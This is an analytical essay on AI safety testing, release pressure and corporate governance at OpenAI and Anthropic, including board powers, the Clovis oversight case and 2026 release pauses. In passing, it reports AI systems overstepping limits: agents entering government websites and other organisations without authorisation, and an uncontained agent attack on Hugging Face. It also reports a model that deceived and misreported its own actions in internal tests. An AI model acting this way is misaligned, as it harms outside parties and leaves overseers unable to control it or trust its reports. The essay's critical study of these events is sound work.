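The NTSB had video, phone records and the legal authority to ask questions, but outsiders studying how release schedules affect the testing of AI models mostly have to rely on staff accounts and the companies' replies.

In 2024, GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use the Preparedness Framework, its new procedure for finding out whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* quotes a representative of the preparedness team, who acknowledged that the launch date had squeezed the tests. The representative called this "just not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

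Sources told Windows Central that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests. A company spokesman admitted that the launch was stressful for the team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer effort by outsiders. More than 100 external testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried to make successive versions of the model misbehave from early March to late June. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in mid-May, about two months after this work began and more than a month before it ended, although it released some voice features later. The two accounts are compatible because the complaints about a single week concerned the tests for catastrophic risks.

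The launch party invitations are more revealing than the length of the tests. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and they may have had good reasons. But once a company has announced the party, a bad result has to be bad enough to justify cancelling it. Evaluators who know this have less reason to pursue an ambiguous finding, and managers have more reason to interpret it generously.

A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing more generally. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises the report, says evaluators were getting only days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI said it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of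 nearly finished models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) makes the same comparison but relies on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Calendar time is a crude measure of how thoroughly a model has been tested. A developer can run thousands of automated test questions in hours and reuse tests it built for an earlier model. A week may be enough if the new model differs only slightly from one that was tested for months. OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable for harms that automated tests can score.

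The case for testing in a few days is less convincing for harms that depend on what people do with the model. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks to watch novices work in a laboratory, and even then their trial was too small to rule out a large effect. A few days are also too short to find a subtle fault, retrain the model and test it again. Testing a nearly finished model helps with the schedule, but any later change gets less scrutiny before release, and the developer has to judge whether that change matters.

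These reports are good evidence that commercial deadlines put pressure on safety evaluation at OpenAI. How much the testing missed as a result is less clear, because nobody outside the company can compare what a week of testing found with what six months would have found. The company has not always put its schedule ahead of safety. In August 2026, it delayed some work on its Astra model over cyber risks.

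### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team's job was to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes the move as part of a restructuring.

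OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, whose reporter updated her article the next day (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) says OpenAI gave a second outlet the same statement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

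As Constantin points out, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the preparedness team since arriving from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Much of the dispute is about whether people who work in different teams but answer to one head of safety still count as a team.

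The new arrangement could improve the testing, because a biologist who works alongside the people building a model may see it earlier and understand it better than someone in a separate department. But she may also start to share their deadlines. Keeping such jobs separate, as Holmstrom and Milgrom advise, would help prevent that. Reporting to Jain protects the biologist only if Jain, not the product team's leader, decides her workload and promotion.

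Constantin's main concern was that no single team now sees all of a model's risks. Some failures span more than one specialty. The attack on Hugging Face involved both hacking skill and a failure to contain the agents, and separate specialists might each have seen only part of the danger. Jain could combine their findings, but doing so for every new model is a large job for one executive who also runs the rest of safety.

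The timing of the reorganisation has encouraged suspicion, since it came weeks after the attack and while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that ETV Bharat puts at up to $1 trillion. Several senior people, including safety leader Johannes Heidecke, had also recently left. A company about to go public has reasons to simplify its structure, but it also has reasons to avoid another public safety failure, so the timing alone is not evidence that investors or the board wanted weaker testing. Better evidence would be whether the evaluators kept their staff and computing time, and whether any of them can still delay a launch.

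### Releasing a system in stages

If testing can't rule out rare harms before release, a developer can give the system to a few people, watch what happens and widen access step by step. Kalra and Paddock favour something similar for cars. They doubt any test method will remove the uncertainty, so they recommend regulations designed to change as the technology does.

How much a stage can reveal depends on how many tasks it includes. The table shows how long a developer would have to wait for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm, if each user completes ten tasks a day.

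| Harm occurs once in | Tasks needed | With 1,000 users | With 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | 3,000 | 7 hours | 26 seconds |
| 100,000 tasks | 300,000 | 30 days | 43 minutes |
| 10 million tasks | 30 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1 billion tasks | 3 billion | 820 years | 10 months |

Testing a system with 1,000 users for a month is a good way to find faults that occur at least once in 100,000 tasks. It will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 10 million tasks, but with a million users each running ten tasks a day, that harm would occur once a day on average.

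The table assumes that the developer notices every harm. In each row, about three harms will have happened, on average, by the end of the wait. If the developer notices only one harm in ten, because users don't report the others or nobody reads the logs, the wait is ten times as long and the expected number of harms is 30. The expected number depends on how well the developer monitors, not on how rare the harm is.

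Staged release works well for harms that are small, quick to appear and easy to notice. For example, a developer might discover that a customer-service agent misreads receipts after it issues three wrong refunds. Finding faults this way is unacceptable when they could kill people, and for a harm as large as an epidemic, the first case is already too late. For the worst harms, a developer has to rely on imperfect tests and limit access in advance.

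A staged release can also miss harms that develop slowly. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot to 1,000 users and multiplies the number by ten each month, and the chatbot begins to damage some users' mental health after three months of use. By the time the first group shows signs of harm, a million people are using the chatbot, even though the developer followed its plan and saw nothing wrong at any earlier stage.

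Testing is also harder when the harm has other causes. People have mental health crises without chatbots, so a single case proves very little. If one person in 1,000 would have a crisis anyway in some period, and a chatbot raises that rate by a tenth, detecting the increase would take about 1.6 million people in each group, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates. A developer with enough users could run this comparison almost for free by choosing at random who gets access first. If it lets enthusiasts or paying customers in first, as companies often do, any difference in crisis rates might only reflect who those users are.

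Early users are also usually less dangerous. A developer may sensibly begin with businesses it knows and trusts, but a month without misuse among them is little evidence about what criminals will try after a public launch. Hugging Face was the victim of a test that took place before any release, so the stages have to begin inside the company, with someone watching who can stop the system at once. Uber had recordings that would have shown its operators looking at their phones, but it didn't review them often enough.

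City AM notes that the EU's AI Act provides for monitoring after release, while US policy leaves much of this to companies. A duty to monitor would help most with harms that companies have little commercial reason to look for.

Developers can limit what a system does at each stage, as well as how many people use it. When Uber resumed testing, it restricted its cars to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 miles an hour instead of 45. A car at 25 has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45, so mistakes are likely to do less damage while the company learns from them. An AI agent could similarly begin without internet access, or with permission to draft payments but not send them.

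These limits make the agent safer to release, but they also reduce what the developer can learn from its use. The developer can learn from a million drafted payments how often the agent gets the amount wrong, but not what happens once the agent can send money and fraudsters try to trick it. Each time the developer removes a limit, it has to start gathering evidence afresh on the harms that the limit prevented. It therefore makes more sense to widen access after an agreed number of closely monitored tasks than on a fixed date, even though customers and investors will find the date easier to plan around.

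## What boards can do and what they have done

A company may plan to widen access to a system only after the system has completed enough closely monitored tasks. The board is usually legally responsible for enforcing that plan when customers are already waiting. Published documents show fairly clearly what the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic may do. It is harder to establish what they have done, because most accounts of a pause or a withheld model attribute the decision to the company as a whole.

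### The money that depended on OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. According to an article in Mint by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, OpenAI promised Microsoft a share of future profits in return, capped at 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board.

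In late 2024, investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI. The money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business, in which investors could own shares and earn unlimited profits. This condition worked like a milestone, but it required a new corporate structure instead of a research result. OpenAI's directors could still refuse to convert, but the company might then have to repay billions of dollars.

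OpenAI first planned to give investors a business free of the nonprofit's oversight. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public as well as the shareholders. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and 26% of the shares. Microsoft had 27%, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

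Funders can therefore change how a laboratory is governed, at least when it needs more money than donors will give. None of these terms set a release date or required a product. Removing the cap on profits changed less than it might seem, since at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion, or ten times what it had invested.

### What the memorandum lets the board do

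OpenAI set out the new arrangement in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of shares, which the Foundation keeps unless its board decides to give them up. Mint's article is therefore wrong to treat the Foundation's 26% stake as a loss of nearly three-quarters of its control.

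On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. This is a strong rule, but somebody has to decide which questions it covers. For example, a launch date may seem like a commercial matter, but it becomes a safety question if it leaves too little time for testing, and the memorandum doesn't specify who decides when that has happened.

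The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The power to halt a release matters because a company sets its thresholds before it knows how a new model will fail. For example, a model might pass every test of whether it helps with weapons, but behave so strangely in one of them that the committee could reasonably delay its release by a month.

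The company must also give the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the company for information. The memorandum doesn't require the committee to run its own tests or publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever refused a release. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum gives him no explicit veto. He can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

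### Checking a critical report card

A year after the deal, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which argues that the Foundation can't control the company because almost the same people run both. It is right about the overlap in membership. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including two bank executives who joined in July 2026. The other two are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

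On safety, the overlap between the boards matters less in law than the campaigners suggest, because directors must put the mission first on either board. It matters more in practice, because the Foundation's board is supposed to replace company directors who put revenue ahead of safety, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards and would be voting on themselves. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training in their duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide.

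Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for adding another director who served only on that board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's. California's memorandum required the extra seat to go to a "current" Foundation director, which could be read as ruling out a newcomer. Delaware asked only for two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board. OpenAI now has two, which meets the minimum even in the report card's assessment.

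The campaigners suspect that OpenAI chose Christiano for publicity during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. That may be part of the reason, but he is also well qualified to question the company's managers. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. According to *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026), he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also joined the safety committee, where one expert's vote should count for more than it does on the 11-member board.

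Christiano's appointment gave OpenAI's board an evaluator but limited his work for the government. He remains a senior technical adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Other claims in the report card are less accurate:

- It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as Mint reports. But the memorandum keeps the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as including safe development.
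- It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own longer explanation spreads the four over roughly two years, so some of them closed before the restructuring.
- It says OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack. The Financial Times dated that disputed change to the end of July, about two weeks after the attack.
- It says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The nearest clause requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge.

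The last clause may be more useful than the one the campaigners imagined. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for engineers to repeat a test that gave worrying results, and the company would find it hard to refuse.

The report card's material on money is more troubling. Citing filings from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, it says chief executive Sam Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and two of his colleagues held shares. The campaigners call this self-dealing. The holdings don't show that OpenAI got a bad deal, or that their owners approved it. But a director who owns part of a supplier has a reason to favour rapid growth even if he has no stake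 in OpenAI.

OpenAI has answered some of these criticisms, though not always in reply to the report card. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general about an earlier petition, OpenAI (2025) said it was confident it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to do so. In July 2026, it defended merging its safety and research teams. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that chief research officer Mark Chen wanted safety engineers to have a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions, and that OpenAI kept the post of head of preparedness.

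### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic announced in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company, would appoint a growing share of its board and eventually a majority. Investors can't simply vote these directors out, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

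The Trust acts through the directors it appoints, so its effect depends on what they do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it develops more dangerous models. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever those safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

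The previous version of the policy required the board to approve any changes, in consultation with the Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, directors whom investors could not easily remove agreed to weaken the pledge. They may have had a good reason, since a pause by one company does little for public safety if a less careful rival takes its place. But the new condition makes the pledge weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut testing short.

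### When must directors notice a bad test?

The clearest legal warning to directors about test results involves Clovis Oncology, which had no products on the market in 2014 and depended on investors' money. Its best prospect was rociletinib, a lung cancer drug that was racing AstraZeneca's Tagrisso for approval in a market worth about $3 billion a year.

The trial's main measure was a surrogate endpoint called the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank. According to the shareholders who later sued, the trial's rules allowed Clovis to count a response only if a second scan confirmed it. The board's own papers showed that Clovis was also counting unconfirmed responses.

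| Date | Response rate inside Clovis | Response rate in public |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58%, with some second scans still to come | 58% |
| Late 2014 | Forecast to be under 60%, perhaps under 50% | 67% |
| April 2015 | 37% to 53%, depending on the group of patients | 59% |
| July 2015 | 42% | 60% |
| October to November 2015 | 28% to 34%, confirmed only | 60% |

The board saw the figures in the first three rows, while management received the 42% figure. The board also received a report that 80% of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed. Even if every response in the 58% figure had been unconfirmed, the confirmed response rate would have been about 46%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later said the true figure at the time was 40%, so the board's information was too optimistic as well as incomplete.

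Clovis meanwhile raised $287 million in September 2014 and more than $316 million in July 2015. The prospectus for the second sale gave the 60% rate, and all the directors signed it a week after managers had received the 42% figure. When Clovis published the confirmed rate in November 2015, its shares fell 70% and lost more than $1 billion in value. It withdrew its application to the FDA the following May.

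The shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They relied on the duty of oversight, usually called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors break it if they set up no system for reporting problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore the problems reported through it. The directors must have known that they were failing in their duty, so carelessness is not enough.

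In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights allowed the main claim to continue. Clovis had a reporting system, since the directors spent hours of their meetings on the clinical trial. But the shareholders had made a plausible case that the directors ignored the system's warnings about the company's most important product. Slights dismissed the claims that some defendants had traded on inside information, because they had sold only small parts of their holdings.

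No court decided whether the directors were liable. At that stage, Slights had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true. The directors disputed them, arguing that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results. Slights also doubted that the shareholders could show that poor oversight caused the loss, because the drug might simply not have worked. The case settled in March 2022, and Clovis agreed to governance reforms and a $2.3 million fee for the shareholders' lawyers (Montgomery, 2022, *Clovis Agrees To Reforms, $2.3M Atty Fee In Drug Trial Suit*).

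#### How far the duty covers AI testing

An AI company's board could easily face a similar situation. Suppose a slide shows that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, with a footnote disclosing that the result came from a version customers won't get. A director who sees the footnote and lets the company advertise the 99% would be acting much as Clovis's directors allegedly did.

FDA rules governed the Clovis trial, whereas much AI safety testing in the US is voluntary. This matters because Slights distinguished between a company's legal obligations and ordinary business risks, and courts are much more reluctant to hold directors responsible for business risks. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that AI regulation is fragmented, while other areas of company law give directors a baseline to work from.

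The duty is therefore most likely to apply where a law requires the test or makes a company keep its published safety commitments, as California's SB 53 does for the largest developers. OpenAI's directors may also be more exposed than most because the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission on safety. A director who knowingly traded safety for revenue would be breaking a legal obligation as well as taking a business risk. That argument is untested. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk.

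Oversight claims are hard to win even in established industries. Boeing's directors settled one in 2021, and shareholders sued again after a door plug failed on one of its jets in 2024. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) reports that the Delaware court confirmed the high standard for such claims in the later case. According to Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*, good records of a sincere effort to monitor risks are a strong defence. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes that only one oversight case has reached trial, and that it settled before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify.

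The duty also doesn't require adequate tests. A board that honestly reviews a one-week evaluation has met it, even if the evaluation should have taken three months. People injured by a model can't enforce the duty either, because directors owe it to the company. Its main value for AI safety is that it makes ignorance a poor excuse. Directors have a personal reason to ask about any warning in the board's papers, so it matters a great deal whether evaluators can get their warnings into those papers.

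### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

AI companies made several costly decisions in 2026 that went against commercial pressure. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with critical cyber capabilities. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

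The classification came from OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, which required stronger safeguards at that level. A rule written in advance makes it easier for managers to slow down, because they don't have to make a new case for the delay. But people still have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI has not said publicly what part its directors played in that judgement or in the August pause.

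In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. On 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It presented these as company decisions, so the role of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is unclear.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the pause came after the company disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

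OpenAI was already under strong outside pressure. According to the report card, California's attorney general had been investigating the Hugging Face attack since early September. The same office could take OpenAI to court over the memorandum. The investigation gave the company a reason to be careful, but there is no evidence that the attorney general asked for the pause.

#### The model OpenAI held back

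The best-documented decision is OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, which it announced on 28 September. According to Beaumont, OpenAI researchers had raised the safety concerns behind the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done.

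*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported its own actions. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stops whenever it meets an obstacle is safe but lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which made it more useful, but this quality was closely related to the one that made it harder to control.

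This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a release, or at least persuade whoever can. The Safety and Security Committee might have used its power in a case like this, but the press accounts do not mention the committee or the board. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that such decisions may be reviewed internally and that the committee oversees them, but it did not show who made this decision.

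The timing also makes the motives hard to separate. OpenAI made the announcement the day before both its own developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump in Washington. It also gave up less by withholding the model than it would have a few months earlier, because it had just begun to release GPT-6 Astra. A bad result for a model that OpenAI had no other product to replace would be a stronger test of its safety staff's influence.

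#### The postponed stock listing

In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because a listing would be inappropriate while concerns about advanced AI were growing. Waiting could relieve some future pressure, since Bernstein's study found that companies produced less valuable patents after they listed. But it is unclear whether Altman delayed the expected listing. StartupCafe, citing CNBC, reports that finance chief Sarah Friar had told employees a month earlier to expect one in 2027, or sooner if the business grew strongly.

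A listing would normally need the board's approval, but the published account attributes the statement to Altman alone. It doesn't show whether directors had discussed the matter, or whether investors had warned that the shares would sell badly after a summer of security incidents.

### Three dismissed researchers

Researchers' warnings helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's board has good reason to care whether researchers feel free to raise concerns. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. They replied with a public letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

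Much of the dispute is about how freely safety staff may talk to people outside the company. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI was writing the rules for that work as it went along, and that he tried to follow them. Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits on models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

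Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but that the IT department failed to do so. She also says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to a news site about new models that would be harder to monitor.

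OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed the three researchers for raising safety concerns. According to Reporter.gr, which relays CNBC, the company also said it agreed with the letter's principle that people should be able to monitor the most advanced models, and that it was investing heavily in this. All three had publicly called for slower development or warned about risks the month before, which makes people suspicious but doesn't prove a connection.

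The two accounts do not directly contradict each other. Korbak and colleagues mainly complain that OpenAI punished behaviour that had been normal a month earlier, so the remaining staff can't tell what is allowed. They do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for their opinions. OpenAI might have had legitimate reasons to protect its secrets and still have frightened people who would otherwise report problems. The emails and policies could settle much of this. The committee has the authority to ask for them, but whether it did is not public.

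The letter's three requests were that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Monitoring matters because many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it to find out what a model was trying to do. A company that gives up this readable reasoning for a faster or cheaper model would have less evidence to show its board after the next incident.

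### Which remedy for which failure?

People who want better oversight of AI companies often recommend several remedies at once, but each addresses a different problem. Independent directors help when the people in charge would profit from an early release, but they help less when nobody tells the directors about a bad result. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Even a fully independent board may not favour unusual safety research, given the evidence that newly independent boards steered companies towards familiar technology.

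If managers are giving the board misleading results, an outside auditor is more useful. An auditor at Clovis could have compared the trial's rules with the published response rate and found the problem in an afternoon. Illinois lawmakers took up outside audits in SB 315, and according to the report card, OpenAI has asked California's governor for independent audits and shutdown controls. But auditors usually check whether a company followed its procedures, so a company whose procedure is a week of shallow tests can pass by running them on time.

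An annual audit would also be too slow for the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 by July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. An auditor who came once a year would mostly examine models that customers no longer used.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for long periods, can see a model while there is still time to change it. In September, Amodei proposed wider access for independent evaluators as the first of three steps towards slower development. The other two were common safety standards among companies in democracies and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Altman promised to match the first step.

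In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. The pilot's rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the right to publish. These are well chosen, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract or can't publish a bad result may become as cautious as an employee.

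Embedded evaluators can inform a decision but can't make it. At OpenAI, the natural arrangement would be for them to report serious concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but has few ways to spot problems itself. Directors would also find it harder to say they had not known about those concerns.

None of these remedies removes the fear of losing to a rival. Suppose two companies are ready to release similar models on the same day, and a proper safety evaluation takes three months. If only one company does the evaluation, the other gets three months of sales to itself. If both do it, neither falls behind the other, so an agreement between companies could greatly reduce the sales each risks losing by testing carefully.

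The White House accord of 29 September is an agreement of this kind. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so either company in the example could still sign it, skip the three months and take the sales. The accord might work if customers or insurers punished a company that broke it, but they would first have to learn of the breach, which requires auditors who are free to publish what they see.
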